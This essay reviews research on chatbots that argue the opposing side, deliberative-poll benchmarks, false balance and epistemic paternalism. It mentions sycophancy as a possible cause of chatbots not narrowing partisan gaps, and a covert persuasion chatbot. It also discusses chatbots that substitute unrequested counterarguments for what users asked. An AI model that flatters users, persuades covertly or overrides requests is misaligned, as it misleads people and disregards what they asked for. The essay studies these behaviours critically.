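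Debating a persuasive or a quarrelsome chatbot did not significantly change people's opinions, but people said that both styles made them reconsider their reasoning. They mostly weighed the persuasive chatbot's arguments, while with the quarrelsome one they mostly tried to strengthen their own and looked for the source of the disagreement. Strengthening their own arguments could be good practice for people who can't yet answer an objection, or it could just make them better at defending a mistake.

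People also noticed when the chatbot argued badly. It repeated itself, lost track of the context, had no experiences to draw on and said little that was new. Weak arguments made some people more confident in their original opinion, and a few people got the chatbot to agree with them. People also liked the argumentative chatbot less, and some complained that it seemed to be arguing for the sake of arguing.

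Tanprasert and colleagues measured critical thinking with a self-assessment questionnaire, and everyone in the experiment debated a chatbot. So the results can't establish that people reasoned better than if they had just thought about the video for a few minutes. But participants' descriptions of their thinking suggest that a chatbot's manner affects whether people examine their own arguments or the chatbot's.

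### Who should build the opposing case?

ArguMentor and the debate chatbots give users an opposing case, but an AI could also ask users to build one themselves. Research on persuasion gives some support to this second approach, since arguments people come up with themselves tend to change their attitudes more, and for longer, than arguments they receive from others. For similar reasons, teachers often assign students in classroom debates to the side they disagree with.

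But the way someone argues for the other side seems to matter. Marginal Revolution's *Does "putting yourself in the shoes of others" reduce attitude change?* (2019) quotes work by Rhia Catapano, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker, who ran three preregistered experiments with 2,734 people. People who took an opponent's perspective while writing arguments for the opponent's view became less receptive to that view than people who only wrote the arguments.

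The researchers attribute this to a mismatch in values. Someone who worries about election security and imagines being a supporter of mail voting might write that it makes voting more convenient, which doesn't address the worry. If they looked for good arguments instead, they might think of the paper ballots, which are relevant to security.

People can also argue the other side against a human opponent. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, had 203 students either debate each other by anonymous chat or write a statement. They randomly assigned each student to defend their own view or the opposite one. Other students then judged who had the better argument and who was only pretending to believe it, and a student had to do well on both counts to win. The exercise also tests understanding, because it is hard to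 sound like a supporter of mail voting without knowing what supporters think.

Students who wrote from the opposite side felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them immediately afterwards, by 0.45 standard deviations, but the effect was no longer detectable about a month later. Students who debated from the opposite side still showed an improvement of 0.37 standard deviations at the follow-up. These results do not show that debate has more lasting effects, because the researchers ran all the debates before the writing sessions and only about 25 students wrote from the opposite side.

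The judges' verdicts were unrelated to how much a student's attitudes changed. Someone can apparently learn to argue the other side convincingly without warming to it, or warm to it without learning to argue its case. Researchers therefore can't use people's warmth toward their opponents to measure how well they understand their opponents' arguments, or the reverse.

### Arguing with an AI, or against yourself

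In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches using an AI partner. Their preregistered experiment involved 527 American Democrats and Republicans, of whom 469 exchanged arguments with a chatbot and 58 wrote an essay alone. The four topics were mail voting, labour unions, public health policy, and oil and gas drilling.

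The researchers asked participants to imagine arguing with an outspoken acquaintance, played by a chatbot, who makes a provocative remark at a party. Half of the participants defended their own view against a chatbot that disagreed with them. The other half had to argue against their own view while the chatbot defended it. For example, an opponent of mail voting in the second group would have tried to argue for it while the chatbot made a long and quite good case against it.

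The chatbot's tone also varied. It tried to win debates, using phrases like "No offense, but...", and looked for common ground in discussions, using phrases like "Help me see what I'm missing..." Some participants could earn an extra £1 for changing the chatbot's mind or showing it a blind spot. The typical conversation took about 16 minutes.

People who defended their own side narrowed the gap between their feelings towards the two sides more than people who argued against themselves did (d = 0.21), and their opinions moved further towards the other side (d = 0.20). Zhu and colleagues had expected people to benefit more from arguing against themselves. The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. A *d* of 0.2 is small, and means that the average person in one group scores higher than about 58% of people in the other.

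*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* appears to be based on the same experiment, so the two are not independent evidence. In the dialogues that were in line with participants' views, the participants defended those views and the AI argued against them.

The comparisons with the essay writers were more surprising.

| Outcome | Defending one's own side: AI compared with essay | Arguing against oneself: AI compared with essay |
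|---|---|---|
| Feelings towards the two sides | Gap narrowed more (*d* = 0.33), narrowly missing significance | No detectable difference |
| Opinion on the issue | Moved further towards the other side (*d* = 0.43) | No detectable difference |
| Momentary empathy | Higher (*d* = 0.74) | Lower (*d* = 0.53) |

People who wrote alone against their own opinion said they understood the other side's perspective better during the task ("momentary empathy") than people who did so with an AI. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an AI eloquently defending a person's real opinion discourages them from reconsidering it.

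These figures are imprecise because only 58 people wrote essays, divided between the two sides. The reported *p*-value for the drop in empathy (0.024) is consistent with a *d* from about 0.1 to 1.0. The essay writers also had no partner, so the effect could come from having an opponent and not from the opponent being an AI. Zhu and colleagues also didn't adjust for the number of comparisons they made, which makes a chance finding more likely.

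The comparison between the two kinds of AI conversation includes many more people, but the conversations differed in two ways. People who defended their own side heard the opposing case, while those who argued against themselves had to make that case and also heard a good defence of what they already thought. So the experiment doesn't show that people gain more from arguments an AI writes than from arguments they write themselves. An AI could ask the mail-voting user to make the supporters' case and then help improve it, without arguing against it.

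Some evidence suggests that a friendlier discussion would work better than a debate. Among people who argued against themselves, those who had the friendlier discussion narrowed the gap in their feelings more than those who had the debate (*d* = 0.26) and reported more empathy. The £1 bonus made no difference to their feelings, though people who could earn it reported somewhat more empathy.

In the groups that had to argue against their own views, 17.3% of participants never did. Zhu and colleagues rightly kept these people in the analysis, because excluding them would have left mainly those who were comfortable playing devil's advocate. The results therefore partly reflect how many people refuse or misunderstand the task, which would also matter to anyone building such a feature.

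Some of the benefit of arguing against oneself may come later. Of the 527 people, 350 returned after two weeks for a second session on a different topic. Those who had argued against themselves with the AI now scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about how readily they take other people's perspectives in general than they had at the end of the first session. Zhu and colleagues compare this to the "sleeper effect" in persuasion research. People may forget the AI's arguments for their old view sooner than the arguments they had to think up against it.

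This result is worth testing in a future study, but the evidence for it is weak so far. The researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance, a third of participants didn't come back, and the comparison group had 10 people. Over the whole study, neither kind of AI conversation significantly changed people's general tendency to take others' perspectives.

The immediate benefits of defending one's own side don't seem to last or spread either. People's opinions on the three issues they hadn't discussed stayed the same. In the second session, which covered a new issue, the gap between people's feelings toward the two sides was no longer smaller than at the start. People who defended their own side with the AI also expressed less support for democratic norms than those who did so in an essay (*d* = 0.35), though many participants had started at the top of that scale and had no room to rise.

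The difference in opponents may explain the contrast with the student debates. Students who argued against their own view also faced someone defending it, but that person was another student, and both had spent 25 minutes preparing. GPT-5.1, the model Zhu and colleagues used, always had a fluent answer. An opponent like that is much more useful when it argues for the view a person has neglected than when it argues for the one they already hold.

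*Meta-Cognition Predicts Attitude Depolarization and Intentions to Engage With the Opposition* found that people can become less extreme while arguing for their own opinions. In a study of 276 people, this was more likely if they felt unsure how well they were arguing. A user who tries to explain why paper ballots don't help, and hears a good reply, may start to feel unsure in the same way.

None of these results directly measures the quality of anyone's reasoning. Kuhn, Bruun and Geithner (2024) found that the reasons people gave for their views became richest after they watched two others with opposing views talk to each other. If the same is true of AI-written conversations, a chatbot could show the mail-voting user an exchange between a thoughtful supporter and a thoughtful opponent. The user would hear good arguments on both sides without having to defend either, and nobody would attack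 their view.

### Comparing AI with deliberative polls

Another approach is to ask whether AI moves people's opinions in the same direction as careful discussion does. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and resources to consider it properly. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and answer the survey again.

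*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four such polls, held in the United States between 2019 and 2023, as a standard for judging AI. The polls covered 65 proposals on subjects including taxes, energy, elections and chatbots. One proposal would have limited mail voting to people with a documented health issue or disability.

The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and had about three quarters of them discuss one group of these proposals with one of six popular AI models. The rest talked to a model about travel. The models' only instruction in the policy conversations was not to reveal their name or maker, so the experiment tested ordinary chatbots rather than ones built for balance. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, while a deliberative poll takes many hours.

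Hewitt and colleagues compared each proposal's average shift in opinion after the AI conversations with its shift in the earlier poll. The two shifts were positively related, both for proposals on national politics and for those on chatbots. The travel group showed no such relationship, so the relationship probably came from discussing the issues and not just from using a chatbot. Opinion shifts did not differ significantly between models, even though people rated some models as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

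In the polls, however, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale. After the AI conversations, it changed by +0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

Opinions can shift in the same direction without the parties moving closer together. An example with invented figures and equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans shows how.

| | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Overall average | Gap |
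|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| After a deliberative poll | 7.2 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| After AI conversations | 7.6 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Overall support rises by 0.6 points in both the poll and the AI conversations. Most of the movement in the poll comes from the party that started further away, while both parties move equally after the AI conversations.

Hewitt and colleagues hadn't planned the comparison between parties in advance. They had planned to measure how spread out people's opinions were, and those results went in the same direction. The standard deviation fell by 0.13 points in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations, although the rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group.

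They suggest that sycophancy may be responsible, since a chatbot is more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear. Their data can't confirm this. Another possible explanation is that each conversation follows the user's interests, so a Republican and a Democrat discuss different aspects of the same proposal. In a deliberative poll, people all read the same briefing and hear one another's concerns.

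### Are the polls a fair standard?

Deliberative polls have an advantage as a standard because people who disagree about mail voting can still agree that the process is a fair way to think about it. Participants hear from both sides, and in earlier polls they learned more about the issues. But someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can do this from a completely neutral position.

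The partisan gap is a less reliable standard than the direction of the shift. Two groups can move closer together because they have heard better arguments, but also because disagreeing face to face is awkward. Disagreeing with a chatbot is less awkward. If social pressure explains part of the narrowing in the polls, AI's failure to reproduce that narrowing is not entirely a fault.

A chatbot could also match the polls without helping anyone to reason. If it just told users what the poll's participants had concluded, and users believed it, their opinions would shift in the same direction as the participants' did. The polls took place before the companies released these models, so the training data may have included reports of the results. Hewitt and colleagues warn developers against training models to match the polls, and note that people can reach the same result in different ways.

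Disagreement with a poll doesn't prove that a chatbot is at fault either, because the chatbot may have given people a relevant fact that the briefing left out. Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues excluded immigration because too much had changed since the most recent poll. All their data come from the United States.

The comparison works best for detecting a chatbot that moves many people in a direction that informed discussion doesn't, particularly if that direction benefits the chatbot's maker. It is much less useful for judging whether a particular user now reasons better, because it measures only how far average opinion moved.

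## When does showing both sides mislead?

The organizers of a deliberative poll give each side a fair hearing because the participants are working out what a government should do. Equal treatment is harder to defend when someone asks a factual question and nearly all the evidence points one way. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether vaccines cause autism and gets one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no". Each paragraph may accurately describe what some people believe, but giving them equal space suggests that scientists are divided. Presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one is called false balance.

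### Balance in climate reporting

The best-known study of false balance, *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), examined a random sample of 636 news stories on global warming that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. About 53% of those gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations explained all the warming. Another 35% mentioned both views but emphasized the human contribution, 6% emphasized doubts about the human contribution, and 6% left those doubts out. Meanwhile, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, was reporting with increasing confidence that humans were contributing.

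Boykoff and Boykoff attribute this to the professional habit of quoting someone from each side, not to reporters' politics. The habit is convenient for a reporter who has neither the time nor the expertise to check who is right. A company that can't check everything its chatbot writes is in a similar position, and may be tempted to have it present both sides too.

These figures are more than 20 years old, and they show what newspapers printed, not what readers concluded from it.

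### Two quotes against a table of numbers

An obvious remedy is to quote both sides but also tell readers how many experts hold each view. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested whether that is enough (*Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, 2016). In one experiment, 393 people each saw one statement and a panel of leading economists' verdict on it.

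| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why US median wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

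Some people saw only these percentages. Others also read short comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed, and knew that Koehler had deliberately picked one from each side. On the first two statements, people who read the comments saw less agreement among the economists and were less inclined to think there was enough to guide government policy. On the last two, where the economists were divided, the comments made little difference. Showing the percentages after the comments instead of before them didn't help.

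Koehler found much the same with films. In three studies with about 800 people, participants estimated a film's overall score from the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews. Those who also read excerpts from the best and worst reviews were worse at telling widely praised films from ones that divided the critics. The effect was modest. In the first study, the average estimate for the praised films was 88.4 out of 100 with the excerpts and 90.0 without them. The effect was largest in the study where people had to rate each excerpt first (0.59 standard deviations, against 0.29 and 0.35 in the other two), which suggests that excerpts distort people's impressions more when people pay more attention to them.

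Koehler asked people what the experts thought, not for their own opinions, and chose subjects that few people feel strongly about. Someone with firm views on climate change might dismiss a lone dissenter more easily, or give the dissenter more weight.

### What four arguments tell a reader

Some of this error is quite reasonable. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the available arguments on a question split 90 to 10 or 50 to 50. A chatbot then shows two arguments on each side. If the reader treats these as four random draws from a large pool, the chance of getting two of each is

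- 6 × 0.5² × 0.5² = 0.375 if the split is 50 to 50
- 6 × 0.9² × 0.1² = 0.0486 if the split is 90 to 10

The 6 is the number of orders in which two arguments for and two against can appear. Seeing two arguments on each side is therefore about 7.7 times more likely under an even split, so the reader's probability for an even split should rise from 50% to about 88%.

The arithmetic is right, but the arguments weren't drawn at random. If the chatbot always shows two of each, the reader was certain to see two of each under either split, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. Disclosing the selection rule prevents this error, at least in a reader who applies it. Even suspecting the rule reduces the error, since a reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot follows it should end up at about 57%.

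But disclosure only stops the reader from learning something false. The reader stays at 50% unless told the true split, even if it is 90 to 10. Even a true count of arguments can mislead, because one good study can outweigh nine bad arguments. Counting is especially unhelpful with a language model, which can produce an argument for nearly anything. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) describes models that justified opposite answers to the same mathematical question, some using ordinary flat geometry and others the geometry of spheres.

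Koehler's participants knew both the selection rule and the split, so the comments should not have changed their estimates. Koehler offers several explanations for why they did. People may know how someone chose a quote and still not discount it enough. Two opposing quotes may encourage people to picture two camps and put their estimate somewhere in the middle. Or seeing disagreement may make everything seem less certain. A chatbot's designer should therefore disclose the rule, but shouldn't count on disclosure to undo the effect of the layout.

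### Warnings, line-ups and statements of consensus

Later experiments in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested other remedies. The 887 participants, mostly German students, watched a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease, in which a guest who rejected the science questioned the vaccine's safety. In all three experiments, the discussion made people less favourable to the vaccine and less willing to have it.

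Inviting five defenders of the vaccine and one opponent, instead of three of each, didn't reliably help. People hadn't simply missed the imbalance, since about 80% remembered exactly how many defenders there were, and the results were the same among only the people who had paid attention. But the total number of arguments never changed, so the experiments don't show whether a chatbot could convey the weight of evidence by giving more arguments for the stronger side.

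Two other remedies worked better. The harm was smaller when a defender rebutted the opponent's claims or when people first read a short warning that explained false balance. The warning protected people's willingness to be vaccinated and their confidence in the vaccine in both experiments that used it, but their general attitude in only one. These effects were small, perhaps because the warning didn't specify whether the discussion people were about to watch was an example of false balance. A chatbot could be more specific and tell people that very few researchers hold the view it is about to describe.

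Stating the expert consensus has had mixed results. Imundo (2021) found in three experiments that reading a contrarian view on climate change lowered people's estimates of how far experts agree, even when the consensus view appeared beside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. According to Northwestern University (2022), where the research took place, a statement of the consensus reduced the weight people gave to climate deniers. But *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* lists studies in which such statements did not change people's own beliefs about climate change or their support for climate policies. Correcting readers' beliefs about what experts think is still an improvement, even if readers don't agree with the experts.

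A chatbot might also present false balance to please a doubtful user. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for this in 135,000 answers on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution from three small, freely available models. None shifted towards false balance when users voiced doubts. On climate change, one of the models, Llama, used about three times as much language asserting the consensus with strongly sceptical users as with neutral ones. Larger models may behave differently. When designers instruct a chatbot to raise the other side, that instruction is probably a greater danger than users' doubts, and the models in this study had no such instruction.

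### Three kinds of question

Such an instruction needs exceptions, and the exceptions depend on what kind of question the user has asked.

| Kind of question | Example | What balance could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fact with strong evidence | Are humans warming the climate? | State the answer and how strong the evidence is, then explain why some people doubt it and how their reasons hold up |
| Open question of fact | Would a higher minimum wage cost many low-skilled workers their jobs? | Give the best evidence for each answer, how experts divide, and what would settle it |
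| Dispute about values | Is higher pay for most low-skilled workers worth some lost jobs? | Give the strongest case for each answer, in terms its supporters would accept |

When a question of fact is settled, a chatbot that tries to be balanced by always arguing against the user's stated view can help some users and mislead others. If a user thinks vaccines cause autism, the chatbot presents the evidence that they don't, which is probably the most useful thing it could add. But if a user already accepts that evidence, the chatbot presents the case against it, even though the user is right.

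Many questions combine facts and values. "Should more people vote by mail?" includes a factual question with a clear answer (can officials recount paper ballots?), a factual question that is hard to study because the pressure happens in private (how often do relatives pressure voters at home?) and a question about values (how much does a secret ballot matter compared with convenience?). In one reply, a chatbot can answer the first plainly, express uncertainty about the second and present both sides of the third.

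Efforts to avoid false balance can also go too far. Boykoff and Boykoff's second measure covered reporting on what to do about global warming. They treated the case for immediate, mandatory action as part of the scientific consensus, so they counted a story as biased if it balanced that case against a cautious, voluntary approach. *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that false balance was a problem in climate reporting, but objects that Boykoff and Boykoff confused scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. A chatbot that made the same mistake would present the need for a carbon tax as a scientific finding, and leave out the views of people who accept the science but would rather spend the money on something else.

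Current models don't seem to sort questions this way. The models in *Confirming Our Biases?* gave a balanced answer at most 11% of the time, and usually not at all. The clear exceptions were abortion and LGBT rights. A model that decides by topic may give a two-sided answer to a factual question about abortion and a one-sided answer to a moral question about taxes.

### Which side is the opposing one?

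Even when balance is appropriate, there may be more than two positions. On mail voting, for instance, a state could send every voter a ballot, send one to anyone who asks, allow it only for people with an illness or disability, or not allow it at all. A user who favours the third option disagrees both with people who want wider mail voting and with people who want none. If a chatbot always presents the case for wider mail voting as "the other side", the user will never hear the argument that even an exception for illness or disability is too generous.

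Guessing the opposing side from the user's party doesn't work well. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, found that Americans' positions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main divide between liberals and conservatives. A chatbot can't avoid the problem by presenting a moderate view, either. *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (2025) points out that moderate views are political positions too, and that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger.

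Stray and colleagues suggest letting the population decide which sides to include. A designer chooses the number of sides, and a clustering method then guarantees a place to any like-minded group that is large enough. With four sides, a group needs a quarter of the population. If only 5% of people want to abolish mail voting, their view is not guaranteed a place, but a view that 30% of people share is, however poor the evidence for it.

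Choosing views by how many people hold them is easier to defend than relying on a programmer's sense of which views are reasonable, but it doesn't account for the strength of the arguments. It can exclude a small minority that happens to be right, which was Mill's first worry. The results also depend on whose opinions the designer counts, since a position with 30% support in one country may be almost unknown in another.

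### Maximum equal approval

The same researchers have a way to judge how fairly an answer treats the sides once someone has chosen them. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, first proposed it in 2025 and called it maximum equal approval. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) defines a neutral answer to a controversial question as one that as many people as possible on each side say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side.

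In *The AI changed my mind. Should it?*, Stray argues that an AI can be neutral and still change people's minds. A developer could train a model to have no effect on how people vote, but the model would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, to stop people from learning anything that might persuade them. Accuracy isn't enough to make an AI neutral, because an answer can deceive people using only true facts. Stray also prefers a structured account of both sides to an answer that merely calls the issue complex.

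The later paper makes the definition precise. Each answer gets an average approval score between 0 and 1 from each side. An answer is on the "Pareto frontier" if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The maximum equal approval answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two scores. The definition needs the frontier because an answer that both sides hate equally also has no gap.

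Stray and colleagues tested this on 20 disputes about values, such as abortion and gun control. They had 7,434 Americans each rate four AI answers without knowing where the answers came from. The test relied on the judgment of people on each side, unlike company tests such as Anthropic's measure of even-handedness.

| Type of answer | Approval on the more conservative side | Approval on the more liberal side |
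|---|---|---|
| Conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The two-paragraph answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. On average, people approved of it nearly as much as an answer that took their own side, but approval fell more on some issues. When the answer added the other side, conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion and liberals' fell by 14% on cutting police funding. One participant rejected the idea of balance on school vouchers, writing that "there are not two sides of this coin".

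None of the 20 issues was purely factual, and Stray and colleagues say that their definition is for disputes about values. But users will also ask about disputes in which one side rejects well-supported facts, so it is worth seeing what happens when the definition is applied to them. The approval scores below are invented.

| Answer to "Are humans warming the climate?" | People who accept the science | People who reject it | Gap |
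|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, and the doubts are baseless | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Yes, with a respectful account of the doubts and replies to them | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Scientists are still debating it | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| No, the warming is natural | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

All four answers are on the frontier, and the third has the smallest gap, so maximum equal approval selects it even though it misrepresents the evidence.

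Stray and colleagues expect people to mark down misleading answers, which would push the result back towards the facts. That could happen here if people who accept the science gave the third answer only 0.20, because its gap would then be 0.35 and the respectful "yes" would win. But this depends on how much they dislike false balance, and many people may not mind it. In a 2022 Pew poll reported by the Columbia Journalism Review, 76% of US adults said that journalists should always strive to give every side equal coverage, compared with 44% of journalists.

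Even the respectful "yes" might not be chosen if there were more wordings to choose from. The definition assumes that approval changes gradually as the wording changes, so somewhere between "yes" and "scientists are still debating it" there should be an answer that both groups like equally. It would be a "yes" hedged enough to satisfy people who think the answer is no.

A designer could avoid this by removing inaccurate answers first and comparing approval only among the rest. In the example, this leaves the first two answers, provided the word "baseless" in the first is justified, and the respectful one wins. But someone then has to judge accuracy, and measuring approval was appealing because nobody had to. Stray and colleagues also argue that most real controversies mix facts with values, and that people often disagree about facts because they trust different sources. That is a good reason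 to explain where a claim comes from, but not to treat every source as equally reliable.

They also argue that a faction excluded from democratic debate may turn against democracy. The respectful "yes" partly addresses this concern, because it includes the doubters' reasons without implying that the evidence supports them.

### Showing an argument with its weaknesses

A supporter of deliberate balance can say much the same about false balance in general. An AI can mention a weak argument without presenting it as a strong one. It can write, "Some people point out that the climate changed long before there were factories. That's true, but it doesn't show that natural causes explain the warming now." The user hears an objection they are likely to meet elsewhere and learns what is wrong with it. The experiments by Schmid and colleagues support this, since rebuttals reduced the harm that the vaccine's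 opponent did.

On open questions, the chatbot has to treat both sides the same way. If it lists the weaknesses of the opposing argument but not of the user's own, it is back to telling users that they are right. One opposing argument is that officials can recount mail ballots, but a recount can't reveal whether a relative stood over the voter. The user's story about a lost ballot also has a weakness, because a single case doesn't show how often ballots go missing. In a dispute about values, the chatbot can correct a false premise, but it has no grounds for calling someone's priorities a weakness.

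The chatbot also has to keep explaining the weaknesses when the user resists, and Cheon's results on this are less reassuring. When a user sounded strongly sceptical, Llama rebutted climate myths more firmly but vaccine myths slightly less firmly. In longer conversations about climate change, where the user grew more sceptical over five turns, it corrected myths more firmly still but stated basic facts less firmly. A designer who relies on rebuttals therefore needs to test them on each subject, over several turns, with a user who doesn't believe them.

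## Does unrequested balance respect autonomy, or is it manipulation?

A user who asks for another argument against mail voting and gets an accurate one in favour instead could complain that the chatbot is meddling in their opinions, or that it used unfair means to change them. Either complaint can arise without the other. A chatbot that announces "You'll have to hear the other side first" invites only the first complaint, because it hides nothing. If a chatbot slips praise for a sponsor's coffee into its answers, the complaint would be about unfairness and not meddling, because nobody designed it to improve the user's beliefs.

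### Improving people's beliefs without asking them

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. A seat-belt law is an example if its only purpose is to protect the people wearing the belts (Pritchard 2013). Epistemic paternalism means interfering with how people inquire, without consulting them, so that they end up with better beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in a 1991 article, "Epistemic Paternalism". Goldman argues that people who control the evidence on a question should sometimes withhold relevant evidence, even when sharing it would be easy. For example, a judge may keep a defendant's past crimes from the jury because jurors who know about them are more likely to misjudge the case.

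A chatbot that volunteers an objection can be interfering with the user, even though it adds information rather than withholding it. Bullock's *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* counts it as interference to tell patients things about their health that they would rather not know. Simpson's *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism* (2022) also counts making people attend to information they don't yet have.

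Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, gives the idea a book-length defence. On that account, a practice is epistemically paternalistic if it meets three conditions:

- It interferes with someone's freedom to inquire in whatever way they see fit.
- It does so without consulting them about the interference.
- Its purpose is to make them epistemically better off, for example by giving them more true beliefs or fewer false ones.

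*Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority* (Croce, 2018) explains that consulting someone means asking them, so it makes no difference whether they would have said yes. An AI that substitutes an argument and explains why therefore meets all three conditions for paternalism, because it still hasn't asked. An AI that offers the argument and waits for an answer doesn't meet them. The covert chatbot in the basic-income experiment doesn't either, and calling it paternalistic would be too kind, because Velez and colleagues were testing whether it could persuade people, not trying to improve their beliefs.

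Neither philosopher defends every such interference. Goldman requires good reason to think that whoever interferes is an expert. He also accepts limits that depend on the controller's power, the scope of the control and the rights of citizens, as Bernal and Axtell (2020) point out in the essay collection *Epistemic Paternalism*.

Ahlstrom-Vij holds that an interference is justified if it meets two conditions. The burden-of-proof condition requires evidence that makes it highly likely that everyone affected will benefit, compared with the relevant alternatives. The alignment condition requires that other kinds of reasons, such as people's welfare, support the interference or at least don't count against it.

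Deliberate balance has trouble meeting the burden of proof. The requirement that it benefit everyone rules out any design that gives the case against vaccines to a user who already accepts the evidence for them. Showing that it is better than the alternatives is harder still. When the Ulm group's system asked permission before presenting an opposing argument, users accepted about three quarters of its offers. A designer who prefers to substitute balance without asking would have to show that this benefits people more than asking does, and the Ulm experiments didn't compare the two.

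Ahlstrom-Vij would not rely on requests or offers, because people overestimate how well they reason and so see why others need help but not why they do themselves. The Ulm result partly counts against this, although agreeing to hear an argument in a paid experiment is easier than asking for one at home.

Croce doubts that Goldman's requirement picks out the right people to interfere, because knowing a subject is different from knowing what will help a particular person learn about it. A geometry teacher may withhold the method for solving a problem so that a student learns to find it, and deciding to do so requires knowing the student as well as geometry. A chatbot may be able to answer detailed questions about election law without having been told that its user has a debate in an hour.

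### What the user was trying to do

Simpson's objection to epistemic paternalism begins with the assumption, shared by Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij, that a true belief benefits someone only if they are interested in the question it answers. Simpson illustrates this by telling readers that 60,817 people attended a particular Australian football match in 1998, which is true but benefits few of them.

A user preparing a speech against mail voting probably wants to know what supporters will say, since they may have to respond, but they don't want the supporters' arguments in the speech. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) describes a similar case, in which someone who wants to protect a forest asks an AI to draft a public comment. If the comment doesn't express that person's position, the AI has distorted their action, even though their beliefs and values haven't changed. An AI that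 raises objections should therefore keep them separate from the speech, where the user can ignore them.

Other users will have heard the objection many times. An election official who has discussed recounts with hundreds of voters learns nothing from another mention of them. Each mention takes little attention, but Simpson argues that attention is limited and that people have good uses for it besides taking in new information, such as reviewing what they already know or working out what follows from it. Even someone who ought to know something about a topic isn't obliged to put it ahead of everything else.

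People's interests also change as they learn. Simpson imagines seeing someone in a library who wants a book on the Vietnam War, and hiding an unreliable one before she reaches the shelf. Hiding it may help her, but she might become interested in war photography or her father's battles along the way, and the bad book might have been a good place to start. Simpson suggests asking her, which makes the help collaborative instead of paternalistic, and usually better. A chatbot can ask more easily than a stranger in a library can, because it only has to add one line of text.

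The most serious objection concerns people whose own rights are in dispute. Suppose a voter who can't leave home because of a disability asks for help defending mail ballots, and the chatbot adds that a ballot filled in at home lacks the privacy of a polling booth. The point is accurate and would not harm most users, but this user has been given an unrequested argument for ending the only way they can vote. A gay couple who ask how to register their marriage and get the case against same-sex marriage would have a similar grievance. Such users may already understand the opposing argument and still object to having to answer it again.

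The alignment condition can take this hurt into account as a non-epistemic reason against interfering, but it doesn't specify how much the hurt should count. Croce notes that Ahlstrom-Vij admits a weak reason against an interference shouldn't always outweigh strong epistemic reasons for it.

To spare the disabled voter, the chatbot would need to know about the disability, which the voter may prefer to keep private. An offer lets the voter refuse, but even an offer can be hurtful, such as "Would you like to hear why some people oppose your marriage?"

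### Why better beliefs matter

Bullock asks epistemic paternalists why better beliefs justify interference. If they answer that better beliefs improve people's lives, the same reasoning will sometimes favour worse beliefs. For example, some patients feel better after taking a sugar pill they think is medicine. An inflated opinion of oneself may also help prevent depression, and it is associated with greater success.

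If a company says its chatbot challenges users for the sake of their wellbeing, then by its own reasoning the chatbot should flatter them whenever flattery would make them happier and leave them no worse off in other ways.

The company could instead argue that better beliefs are valuable in themselves. It would then have to explain why a slightly more accurate view of mail voting justifies overriding what a competent adult has asked for, and Bullock finds it implausible that this kind of value is ever enough. Pritchard replies, in Croce's summary, that losing a little autonomy now may leave people better able to think for themselves later. This claim can be tested for chatbots, but the experiments so far give it little support, since few have found lasting improvements in reasoning.

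A third answer is that unrequested balance can support autonomy. Choosing freely involves knowing something about the options. A user who opposes mail voting because of one lost ballot isn't freer for not knowing that voters can track their ballots. Ahlstrom-Vij similarly replies to critics who appeal to autonomy that the purpose of such practices is to make it "easier to form beliefs and desires in an informed manner" (quoted in Bernal and Axtell).

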